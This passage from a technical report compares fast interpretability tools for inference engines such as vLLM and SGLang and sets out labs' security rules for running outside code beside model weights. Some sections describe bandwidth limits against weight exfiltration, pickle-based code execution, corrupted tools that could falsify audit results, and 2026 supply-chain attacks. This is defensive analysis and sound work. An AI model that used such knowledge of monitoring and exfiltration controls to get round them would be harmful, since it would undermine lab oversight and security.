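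This second test included no other tool. The developers tried to include nnsight's vLLM version, but it ran out of memory on several machines, even with small models and little more than 100 samples. The factors of 8 to 45 therefore come from a 30-billion-parameter model, and nobody has measured them at a trillion parameters.

vLLM-Lens is fast partly because it does so little. It handles only the residual stream, and the developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens to people who need other activations. They were also working on what they call a "Garcon style interface", presumably one that would let researchers attach functions of their own. Anthropic's 2021 description was thus still useful as a model for an outside team more than four years later, although the team had two mature open libraries to copy from.

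### DMI-Lib: hooks inside a CUDA graph

Goodfire could do without CUDA graphs because it needed only prefill. A researcher who wants to follow a model's activations while it generates an answer also needs decode. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make hooks work with CUDA graphs by including them in the recorded graph.

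DMI-Lib is a system from the University of Maryland. A programmer adds two lines of code for each activation of interest. At that point in the model's computation, the GPU runs a small operation that copies the activation to a reserved area of its own memory. Because this is a GPU operation and not a Python function, the engine can record it in the CUDA graph and replay it with the rest of the graph. A separate program on the CPU collects the copies and matches them with their texts and tokens, much as in Goodfire's fork.

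Yu and colleagues first measured the slowdown in Hugging Face Transformers, with seven hooks in every layer and models of up to 14 billion parameters. DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time, ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60%, and nnsight added 54% to 71%. The researchers then served models with vLLM, where DMI-Lib increased the delay per token by about 6% on average under moderate load.

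In a further experiment without the GPU-side copying, the same hooks fell back on Python functions and added 64% to the time of a decode step, instead of 5%.

Even when the hook is recorded, DMI-Lib is still limited by how fast data can leave the GPU. In a prefill test with all 325 hooks switched on, including full attention patterns, it made the model take roughly seven to eight times as long. More memory for the copies only delayed the slowdown. DMI-Lib added 692% to the running time, hardly better than the 807% added by the simpler PyTorch hooks. When Yu and colleagues let DMI-Lib skip some requests, the added time fell to 56%.

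Garcon's designers had this problem in mind when they let researchers shrink the data on the server. A lab's own tool is subject to the same limit and can avoid it only by saving less data or doing more of the analysis on the GPU.

Hooks can also change the result slightly. Engines often merge several operations and keep the intermediate values at high precision. If a hook falls between those operations, the GPU has to round the values to 16 bits, write them to memory and read them back. Yu and colleagues found that most hook points left a small test model's output identical to the last bit, but those on the attention queries and keys did not. The differences disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

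DMI-Lib has about 10,500 lines of code, ten times as many as Garcon. Much of the difference probably comes from its low-level GPU code and export system. For models split by tensor parallelism, DMI-Lib saves each GPU's share separately, and users have to join the pieces themselves. Yu and colleagues tested this on up to four GPUs, so the low overheads are promising but weak evidence of how it would perform on a trillion-parameter model.

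### OrigaMI: compiling interpretability into the engine

In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) compile the whole interpretability method into vLLM. They reviewed 20 published methods and found that eight kinds of hook location in each layer were enough for all of them. A developer specifies where a method reads or writes activations, what it calculates and when it runs. For example, one method compares the activation at layer 12 with a given vector and, if the two are similar enough, adds a steering vector at later layers.

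The compiler inserts these operations before vLLM records its CUDA graphs. The operator can then switch a method on or off in microseconds while the model is serving users. Otherwise, the operator would have to run without CUDA graphs or restart the engine, which took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model.

OrigaMI reduced vLLM's throughput by 1.84% on average across nine methods and four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. Blum and colleagues also found that steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2% in OrigaMI, compared with 154% in nnsight and 443% in TransformerLens, both older libraries.

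nnsight's 154% looks much worse than the 54% to 71% in the Maryland tests, but the baselines differ. Yu and colleagues compared nnsight with Transformers, while Blum and colleagues compared it with vLLM, which is much faster to begin with. The tasks were different too.

Some methods still add substantial delay and memory use even when the hooks themselves add little. A sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time between tokens by 3% to 9%, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 14% to 43%. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B, five autoencoders took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, which vLLM would otherwise have used to serve more requests. OrigaMI can return that memory to vLLM while the autoencoders are switched off.

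Blum and colleagues also found a way to read attention patterns at close to the speed of FlashAttention, which never stores them. Their replacement, FlashInspect, saves only the weights above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. The GPU works through the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps a running total of their scores (after exponentiating them, so that all are positive):

```
block 1:  scores 6, 3, 1    total 10    shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.1    keep 6 and 3
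block 2:  scores 10, 20     total 40    shares 0.25, 0.5        keep 10 and 20
end:      6/40 = 0.15    3/40 = 0.075    10/40 = 0.25    20/40 = 0.5
          drop 6 and 3, return 0.25 and 0.5
```

A token's share can only fall as the total grows, and the total never shrinks. The GPU could safely discard the third token after the first block because its share of 0.1 was too low. The final weights add up to 1, so no more than five can exceed 0.2, however long the text is. This method increased the time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for calculating the scores a second time.

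OrigaMI suits an operator who knows in advance which methods to run. It is less convenient for a researcher who wants to try a new idea every few minutes, because new methods must be compiled before serving begins. A developer also has to place the hooks by hand for each new architecture, and the system does not fully isolate one method's memory from another's.

### vLLM Hook and the 12.23% figure

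IBM's vLLM Hook began as a plugin with ordinary PyTorch hooks. Yu and colleagues tested that first version and called it unusable because, even with one request per second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token as in plain vLLM. Each hook stopped the model while moving data to main memory, and none worked with CUDA graphs.

Ko, Fang and colleagues released a redesigned version of vLLM Hook in November (*vLLM Hook v1*, 2026). It now records its operations in the CUDA graphs by default, as DMI-Lib does, so the earlier measurements no longer apply. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead during decode as small but do not give a number.

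*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a set of slides from an event at the machine learning conference ICML, includes some timings. In one demonstration, detecting malicious instructions hidden in a prompt increased the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds. In another, steering a small model took 2.712 seconds, compared with 25.122 in Transformers. These are single demonstrations with short runs, and a system that saves every layer under heavy load would do worse.

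In the same slides, vLLM's built-in feature for extracting activations scores 12.23% for "programmability" and vLLM Hook scores 100%. These scores come from a survey of more than 600 papers at six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026, and do not measure slowdown. Ko and Chen do not define the score on the slide, but the natural reading is that the built-in feature supports about one in eight of the techniques in those papers.

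The 100% score calls for some scepticism because the developers scored their own tool. Version 1 includes code for saving the residual stream, saving queries and keys, and steering. Users can add other tasks, but they still have to turn off CUDA graphs to use ordinary PyTorch hooks. The score probably reflects what a user could program with the tool, not what is ready to run at full speed.

### Extraction built into vLLM

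The built-in feature exists mainly to collect activations for training draft models. Many engines use these small models for speculative decoding, in which the draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models work better if they can see the large model's activations, so their developers need a lot of activations for training. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) explains that developers had either collected them in Transformers, without vLLM's speed, or patched vLLM heavily and repaired the patches whenever its internals changed.

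Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has offered a third way to save activations. It passes them to a dummy draft model, which only stores them in the memory that vLLM normally uses for attention. Another part of vLLM then writes them to disk. vLLM's developers could reuse existing code for almost every step, and the feature adds no overhead for users who don't use it.

When Schmitt-Ulms described vLLM's built-in feature, it covered only prompt tokens and models that fit on one machine, and vLLM had to wait while it wrote each file. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports a comparison by DMI-Lib's own developers on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token as the built-in feature, including values inside the attention and feedforward blocks. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that the built-in feature also takes up GPU memory that IBM's own plugin leaves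 free.

Still, the feature shows how the need for special tools could shrink. Companies that serve models want activations for commercial reasons, and vLLM's maintainers now look after part of the code that interpretability researchers would otherwise have to write. An outside researcher who needs only the residual stream of a prompt may not need a plugin.

### interp-engine and academic tools

Neuronpedia published interp-engine on 31 August 2026. According to *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), the organization wrote the tool from scratch to run its public website, where visitors steer models and trace their features. By default it uses vLLM, which is fast, but it also gives access to 34 standard points in a model. These points have the same names in every architecture, a feature that made TransformerLens popular.

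Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of the Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration of one interpretability method on the same model, the advantage was about sevenfold, probably because the demonstration measures a single task while the first figure measures many requests at once. The announcement doesn't include a comparison with plain vLLM, so it doesn't show how much the hooks themselves slow the model down.

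Support for several GPUs does not guarantee this kind of speed. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a tool for models of up to 70 billion parameters and reports a speedup of up to 41 times. The baseline reran the model for every layer, so most of the speedup came from saving all the layers in one run. The tool processed about 21 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would take four and a half years, though this tool saved every layer and Goodfire saved only one.

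### How far scale explains in-house tools

The tests have different baselines, so their percentages cannot form a ranking:

| Tool | Runs on | Largest model in the tests | Measured cost of the hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's fork | SGLang | 1 trillion parameters | No comparison with plain SGLang |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | 1 trillion | About 20%, measured at 30 billion |
| DMI-Lib | Transformers or vLLM | 14 billion | 0.4–6.8% in Transformers, about 6% in vLLM |
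| OrigaMI | vLLM | 123 billion | 1.84% on average |
| vLLM Hook | vLLM | 8 billion, in IBM's slides | 1–2% in two demonstrations |
| interp-engine | vLLM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No comparison with plain vLLM |

They do agree that the older open libraries were far too slow to collect billions of activations from a large model. A lab that tried TransformerLens for this in 2024 or 2025 would have had a good reason to give up. The difference matters much less for small experiments. A test on 20 prompts that takes two seconds in vLLM-Lens would take a minute and a half in TransformerLens at the same ratio, and a researcher might be willing to wait that long.

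The large slowdown ratios come from models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, so model size cannot be the direct cause. The libraries were slow because they ran models outside an inference engine, or inside one in a way that slowed it down. At a trillion parameters, this slowness becomes a serious obstacle because the model needs many GPUs and every wasted hour costs more. Some tools also ran out of memory or could not split the model across machines.

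Small outside teams have since overcome most of these difficulties. The download page for *vLLM-lens* lists Alan Cooney as the only developer and credits a colleague with one of the main ideas. If one developer can build such a tool in public, a lab doesn't have to keep its tool private or write everything itself just because its models are large.

But the developers of these tools started from engines that already ran the models. SGLang's developers, for example, supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release and had worked out how to split it across GPUs before any interpretability researcher worked with it. Only the lab can do that work for a closed model. Scale was a much better reason to build a tool in 2021, when Anthropic built Garcon and neither vLLM nor SGLang existed, than it is now.

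The new tools also depend closely on their engines. vLLM-Lens has to read vLLM's list of where each request begins, and OrigaMI needs a map of the places in vLLM's code where it can insert operations. Yu and colleagues designed DMI-Lib's hooks to work in any PyTorch model, but they still had to write separate code to connect the hooks to vLLM and Transformers. A lab with its own engine could reuse the ideas and perhaps some of the GPU code, but it would have to write the connecting code itself.

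Large models need an inference engine, and fast hooks have to work inside it, so the people who control the engine are in the best position to add them. Whether a lab can adopt one of these plugins therefore depends on the software it already has. A lab that runs its models on a modified copy of vLLM or SGLang could adopt one with modest changes, but a lab that wrote its own engine has little to adopt.

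Outside tests show that open tools can now handle a trillion parameters, but no published test includes a lab's own system, so it is unknown whether the open tools are better or worse than what the labs have. Hooks may slow Anthropic's customized inference stack by 2% or by 30%, and the stack may save fewer kinds of activation than interp-engine does.

### Coding agents and the price of a custom tool

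Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, could change whether labs build their own tools or adopt open ones. Lin says Neuronpedia built interp-engine with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance". The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents could add new hooks to their plugin fairly easily, and Cooney tells users who want a custom hook to edit the source code, preferably with an agent's help.

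Using an agent to modify an open library blurs the difference between adopting a library and building a private tool. In 2022, a library that covered only the residual stream would have been of little use to someone who studied neurons. Now a researcher can download vLLM-Lens, have an agent add the missing hook and keep the modified copy. A lab could do the same without telling anyone.

Agents were less help with the engine itself. The vLLM-Lens developers noticed that agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, so their announcement explains how the plugin works. That was in April 2026, and agents have improved since. A lab also has an advantage because it can give its agents the full source code of its engine and let them ask the engineers who wrote it.

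The code also has to be checked, because most of the mistakes described in this and the previous sections produce no error message. A hook may read a partial sum, label a token wrongly or silence a neuron in somebody else's text. An agent can make such a mistake as easily as a person can, and a researcher may build months of work on it. Lin's team compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools. A lab with a private tool for a secret model has no such independent check unless it builds a second implementation.

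Agents also make open libraries easier to adopt. TransformerLens contributors, for example, wrote adapters with Claude. On balance, agents probably strengthen the case for building, at least in a lab, because they reduce the work for both options, but an adopted library still ties the lab to outsiders' decisions about names, features and release dates. This reasoning applies less to a small university group, which has fewer people to check the code and gains more from sharing that work.

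Now that code takes less work to write, labs have a reason to keep replacing and extending their own interpretability tools, and one of the better arguments for switching to somebody else's is gone. This can't explain why the labs began building their own, since programmers still had to write most of the code by hand when Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their first tools.

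## What security rules imply for outside code

Coding agents make open libraries easier to adapt, but a lab still has to decide whether to run those libraries next to its weights. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot take the weights back. An interpretability tool runs on the same machines as the weights and extracts internal data from the model. Many of these tools also run whatever code a user sends. The security argument is that a lab should therefore write such a tool itself, so that it knows where every line of code came from.

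### Code that arrives with the request

Garcon and recent versions of nnsight both send Python functions between machines using cloudpickle, which extends pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. Pickled data contains instructions for rebuilding each object, and a server follows them when it loads the data, so code can run before anyone calls the function. Once called, the function can do anything the server process can do, such as read files or open network connections. The function `silence` only sets one neuron to zero, but the server can't reliably verify that before running it.

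One solution is to accept code only from people the lab would trust with the weights. Another is to run the server in an isolated environment with no passwords, no unrelated files, and no outside connection except the one for results.

Isolation works less well for interpretability hooks than for most software, because a hook changes activations in the memory of a process that also holds the weights. The closed environment can stop the hook from sending the weights elsewhere, but not from reading them. The lab could move the hook into a separate process, but the model would then have to pause at each hook point, send the activation over and wait for the result.

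A narrower interface reduces the risk. The earlier version of nnsight sent a graph of listed operations, which a server can check one by one. This is less flexible than the arbitrary functions Kramár wanted, and permitted operations can still return a lot of data. Writing the tool in-house does not remove the problem, as Garcon shows.

### The labs' security standards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. To access the model's weights, employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission is temporary.

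Anthropic counts compromised software libraries among the main ways an attacker could reach the weights. In response, it scans its dependencies (the outside packages its software needs), verifies packages, and requires extra review for some changes to sensitive code. Anthropic uses these measures to manage outside code, and would not need them if it banned such code.

The 2025 ASL-3 standard is not designed to stop what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's definition includes anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, which presumably covers many interpretability researchers. The standard relied largely on trusting these researchers, whichever tool they used.

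Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind the standard, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the notes on the safety levels in an appendix. In its current safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to prevent sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft. This matters for a tool that can edit activations, because a corrupted copy could change a model's behaviour or falsify audit results.

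OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contain similar rules in less detail. Google sets security levels that correspond to those of RAND, an American research organization, and recommends higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. It also warns that the strictest levels may slow innovation.

Both companies' frameworks share some wording with the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but may also show this in other ways.

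| | Access to the weights | Data that leaves | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Security key, a reason and a second person's approval | Limited bandwidth, with blocks on suspicious traffic | Approved programs only on staff devices; scans of dependencies |
| OpenAI | Authorized staff only, with regular reviews | Rate limits and monitoring; outbound connections restricted by default | Models run in sandboxes (isolated environments) |
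| Google | Access management; from level 3, measures against one person gaining access alone | From level 3, measures against data theft | From level 2+, possibly sandboxes for untrusted inputs |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Only required software and people, checked at least every six months | Methods such as limits on output rate | Security review of software with access to the weights; sandboxes |

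Apart from Anthropic's checks on dependencies, these rules apply no matter who wrote a program. A company that follows the EU code has to authorize any tool with access to unreleased weights and review its interface, even if its own staff wrote the tool.

The EU code also assumes that some such tool exists. Companies that sign it promise to give their model evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including activations and gradients where appropriate, and to protect the model during the evaluation. The same applies to independent outside evaluators.

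The access rules in the EU code concern unreleased weights, so they do not apply to Google DeepMind's work with Mishax on Gemma.

### How limits on outbound data affect research

Anthropic describes its bandwidth limits as more experimental than its other measures. The limits slow the flow of data out of the secure environment. Because a model's weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them all, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time. Eventually, it may have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

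Anthropic has not published the limits, but an invented one of 10 megabits per second shows how they would affect an interpretability tool. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that experiments with Garcon often involved tens of gigabytes of data. The example uses 50 gigabytes and a model with a trillion parameters:

```
all weights at 2 bytes each, 2 TB           18.5 days
data from one experiment, 50 GB             11 hours
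top-10 list for every neuron, 0.4 GB        5 minutes
one access key, 1,000 bytes                 less than 1 millisecond
```

A limit on how fast data can leave the lab's secure environment would slow theft of the weights, but it would also make a researcher wait overnight for the results of an ordinary experiment. The 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2 could never leave such an environment. A lab with strict limits therefore has to store activations, train sparse autoencoders and make plots inside it, and send out only small results.

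Garcon's method of shrinking data on the server therefore also suits a lab that restricts outbound data. An open library that can run the user's code beside the model would suit such a lab too, but a tool that sends every activation to a notebook would not.

Limits on how fast data can leave a server do little to protect passwords and access keys, which are small enough to send quickly even over a slow connection. To keep them from leaking, the lab also has to control which outside addresses the server can contact.

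### Packages compromised in 2026

Attackers have repeatedly used popular open-source packages to steal access keys. On 30 April 2026, the developers of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organizing PyTorch model training, announced that someone had put malicious code into their package. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces their advisory, which lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as affected and describes code that appeared to collect passwords and keys. The developers told users to replace all credentials that might have leaked, rebuild affected systems and stay on version 2.6.1.

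In October 2026, attackers published malicious copies of LiteLLM, a library that gives programmers one interface to many companies' models (Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). Users download the package about 23 million times a week, and attackers had already compromised it in March, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*В PyPI-пакет и Docker-образ с LiteLLM подставлено вредоносное ПО*, 2026). The October version also searched for credentials.

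One attack reached a frontier lab. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised more than 170 packages in the main JavaScript and Python repositories, including some from TanStack, a collection of tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had affected two employees' devices and taken a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or intellectual property, but it replaced the certificates that identify its apps as genuine.

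These cases show that outside code is a real risk even for a well-funded lab, although none of them involved an interpretability library and, as far as OpenAI could tell, it did not lose any weights. OpenAI was already introducing a rule that blocks very new package releases. The rule would have prevented the download, but it had not yet reached the two devices.

### How Google imports outside code

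Google has published unusually detailed rules for outside code in google3, its main internal codebase. Engineers copy the source code into a directory called `//third_party`. Google tells its engineers that outside code with a suitable licence saves time and fits the company's values.

At Google, a new package needs approval from a reviewer on the third-party team and from at least one other engineer who will share responsibility for it. Some programming languages also have their own reviewers. Google promises a first reply within about two business days. Its security team reviews new packages separately and can ask for changes or limit who may use them, but this usually does not delay a launch. Engineers can later modify the package without going back to the third-party team. If TransformerLens had a suitable licence, these reviews would hardly justify spending months writing a replacement.

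Maintenance is more demanding. Under Google's *//third_party Owners' and Users' Responsibilities*, engineers who import a package become its owners. They must watch for vulnerabilities, fix them promptly and use a version that its developers still support. An owner who leaves must find a successor or delete the package. Teams that use the package must fix their own code when an update breaks it, usually with about 30 days' notice.

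Google's *The One Version Rule* allows only one version of each package in the directory and counts modified copies as versions. Otherwise, a program could depend on two packages that each need a different version of a third. Teams can easily get an exception for less than a month, but longer ones need a director's approval, and permanent ones are rare.

This could make TransformerLens awkward to import because it depends on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which changes often. If another team at Google still needed an older version of Transformers, one of the two teams would have to change its code or ask for an exception. Mishax largely avoids this problem because it has two small dependencies.

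Google applies the same system to its own open-source projects, which must move into `//third_party` before release even if Google owns all the code. If Mishax and Penzai came from google3, these rules applied to them too. Google has separate policies for some projects outside google3, and Google DeepMind's interpretability code may fall under one of them.

### Copying and freezing a library

None of these documents shows a lab rejecting an interpretability library on security grounds. The labs also run plenty of outside code. Garcon uses the open-source package cloudpickle, and Mishax uses greenlet. If a lab already trusts PyTorch with its weights, it can't reject TransformerLens merely because outsiders wrote it.

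A lab can copy one version of a library, review it and keep using it without installing new releases. A later compromised release then has no effect on the lab's copy, which is why PyTorch Lightning's developers told users to stay on 2.6.1. The same precaution works for a small library, where fewer people might notice a compromised release. Many companies depend on PyTorch and have reason to check it, while vLLM-Lens lists a single developer.

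Reviewing a small library takes little time compared with writing and maintaining a tool. At a guessed rate of 200 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 53 hours to review the 10,500 lines of DMI-Lib and five hours to review a tool the size of Garcon. Any dependencies the lab doesn't already use add to this time. AI models can do part of the review. Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

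If a lab freezes a library at one version, it gets security fixes and corrections late or not at all, and it has to read each new release to decide what to adopt. Google normally forbids versions that their developers no longer support, so an owner there can't keep a frozen copy indefinitely. This would affect a team that imported TransformerLens for its old HookedTransformer class, which the developers plan to remove.

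OpenAI's minimum age for new releases is a compromise between freezing a package and updating it immediately. The short delay gives other users time to discover malicious code. Interpretability researchers can usually wait, since they rarely need a library's new features urgently.

The rules on access would still apply even if reviewing outside code took no effort. Whether a lab adopts nnsight or writes its own tool, it has to run the tool in a secure environment, connect it to the approval system, record who uses it and limit what comes out. An outside library could run inside the kind of hardened environment that Anthropic was hiring someone to build in 2026.

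Engineers can build these controls into the interface of a lab's own tool, for instance by letting a researcher read activations but not request whole weight matrices, as Garcon allowed. With an outside library, they would have to add the controls around it or maintain a fork. Security therefore gives labs a fairly good reason to control the server and its interface, but a weak one to rewrite the code that reads and changes activations.

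### Refusing outside code and withholding one's own

A lab that refuses an outside library wants to keep out malicious or faulty code. A lab may also choose not to publish its own tool because the code could reveal how an unpublished model works or how employees connect to the servers that hold its weights.

Anthropic's treatment of Garcon does not fit well with a strict policy of secrecy. Elhage and colleagues described how the server communicates and that it accepts arbitrary Python code, which would be useful to an attacker. But they withheld the implementation, which was so closely tied to Anthropic's models that publishing it could well have exposed details of them.

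Google DeepMind's release of Mishax shows how a lab can publish a tool without exposing a secret model. A patch for an unpublished model would have to include lines of that model's source code, but the lab can keep its patches in a private file, separate from the public software that applies them.

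## What labs use in their published work

A lab's papers and code releases give some idea of what tools its researchers use, although a lab can publish results without releasing the tools behind them. Anthropic's publications suggest a rough division between internal tools for Claude and community tools for models that anyone can download. What is known about Claude fits this division, but there are several exceptions among downloadable models, including in some of Anthropic's own releases.

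### Research on Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. They describe the model as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", so they withheld its size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer. If a paper like this one doesn't mention software, that tells us little about what the researchers used, because describing the tool could reveal some of what they wanted to withhold.

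In 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These diagrams show which internal features contributed to an output and how they affected one another. Hanna and colleagues report that no public implementation of the method existed when they wrote circuit-tracer, so Anthropic must have used unreleased code. That code could still have used an open library to read the activations.

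In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) apply a new method, the Jacobian lens, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They thank Anthropic's training and inference teams for supporting interpretability work on production models. They also credit Mateusz Piotrowski with building the infrastructure that made the lens efficient to compute and, separately, with preparing the open-source version.

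Piotrowski was also one of two main authors on circuit-tracer, which runs on TransformerLens. Anthropic had someone who knew a community library well working on infrastructure for Claude, so a lack of familiarity cannot explain why it builds its own tools.

The other paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), is about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary sentences. The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic used them in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, and the paper includes a result from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In their acknowledgments, the researchers name 16 people at Anthropic who helped with infrastructure, but no software. Samuel Marks co-authored both this paper and the nnsight paper.

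Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. During the model's audit, the NLA's descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. To find such problems in time, a lab's interpretability tool has to work on versions of a model that may exist for only a few days or weeks and that nobody outside the lab sees.

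### circuit-tracer, an Anthropic method on a community library

In May 2025, Anthropic open-sourced a library for generating attribution graphs on open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, with two staff researchers as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added it to the site. The team had already used the tools to study two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

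The method relies on transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of reconstructing an activation it predicts a feedforward block's output from the block's input, using a few active features. To draw a graph for one prompt, circuit-tracer works roughly as follows:

1. It runs the model and records which transcoder features are active at each token.
2. It freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalization steps. With these fixed, each feature's input depends linearly on the features before it.
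3. It runs one backward pass from a feature, which gives the direct effect of every earlier feature on it.
4. It repeats this for other features and for the most likely next tokens, then removes weak connections.

Suppose a feature in layer 5 of the toy model has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction (0, 1), so it adds (0, 2) to the residual stream. A feature in layer 6 reads the residual stream with weights (1, 3). If the frozen scaling factor is 1, the direct effect of the first feature on the second is 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6.

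circuit-tracer gets its access to the model from TransformerLens. Its main class is by default a subclass of HookedTransformer, which means that it inherits all of that class's code, including the hooks. Hanna and Piotrowski could concentrate on attribution and on saving memory. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps part of each one on disk until it needs it. Hanna and colleagues say that earlier open-source work on such circuits had stopped at 2 billion parameters, while theirs reached 14 billion.

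Circuit-tracer used TransformerLens, whose HookedTransformer did not support Gemma 3, so its developers added nnsight as a second option. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could now handle any model in Hugging Face's Transformers once a user had written a simple mapping. In circuit-tracer's instructions, Hanna and colleagues still describe the nnsight option as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient.

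TransformerLens' developers plan to remove HookedTransformer. When they do, circuit-tracer's maintainers will have to rewrite their default option or stay on an old release. A lab can accept that disruption more easily in a public research tool than in one it needs for an audit.

### The Jacobian lens

For the public version of the Jacobian lens, Anthropic apparently used no interpretability library at all. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, like the one in Penzai's linear approximation of a layer. Here it shows how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the residual stream at the end of the model:

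```
J      = average of  d(final residual stream) / d(residual stream at this layer)
scores = W_U · normalize(J · h)
```

The average covers many prompts and token positions, h is the activation of interest, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough description of the activation. In one example, the prompt contains a face drawn with keyboard characters. The word "nose" appears in the lens at the character for the nose, although the word is not in the prompt.

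Using the lens takes little computation, but creating it takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry in the residual stream. The toy model would need two passes per prompt. The invented model, whose residual stream has 12,288 entries, would need about 12.3 million passes for the 1,000 prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used, although a GPU can process many of them together. The number of passes is presumably why Piotrowski had to build infrastructure for creating the lens.

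Inference engines normally run only forward passes. Fast vLLM plugins could read the activations of a trillion-parameter model, but they could not create this lens, which also requires backward passes. A lab that invents methods needs access to both its training software and its inference stack, and no open interpretability library can provide that for a closed model.

The public code is much simpler. In codekk's *jacobian-lens*, a repost of Anthropic's instructions, users load a model with Hugging Face's Transformers and pass it to the lens. The examples use Qwen. The instructions don't mention TransformerLens or nnsight, possibly because the lens needs only the residual stream after each layer, which ordinary PyTorch hooks can read.

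Anthropic calls the code an unoptimized reference implementation and does not maintain it or accept contributions. Outsiders can use it to check and copy the method, but Anthropic probably runs different code on Claude.

Anthropic also invited a public review. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes how the reviewer and two researchers from the MATS training programme reproduced the lens on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6. They used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and found that a coding agent could reproduce the lens fairly well from the paper alone. They also tried a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, where four prompts took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. For still larger models, the reviewer expects the main difficulty to be getting a backward pass to work with the residual stream at all.

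The reviewer considers the method worth replicating on Gemini. Doing so will probably require new code, because Anthropic's version works only with a PyTorch model in Hugging Face's format. Even an independent researcher working with GPT-2 rewrote the core of that version. In *J-Lens*, an account of a failed replication, the researcher explains that PyTorch no longer supported their older type of Mac, so they used Anthropic's code only as a reference. A lab can adopt another lab's idea without its software if the method is this easy to rewrite.

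### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text. The second reads only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

```
fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)
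                         / (average squared distance from the mean activation)
```

If the average squared distance is 10 and the average squared error is 2.9, the score is 0.71. Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This method needs little from a hook library. Researchers have to extract activations from one layer of the original model, but they don't have to change anything in the middle of a forward pass. They give an activation to the first model by putting it in the prompt in place of one token's starting vector, so an inference engine that accepts such vectors as input can run that model.

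Anthropic's public version works this way. Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* page links to instructions for running the Qwen 2.5 version in SGLang. Hugging Face's *NLA Models* also lists versions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

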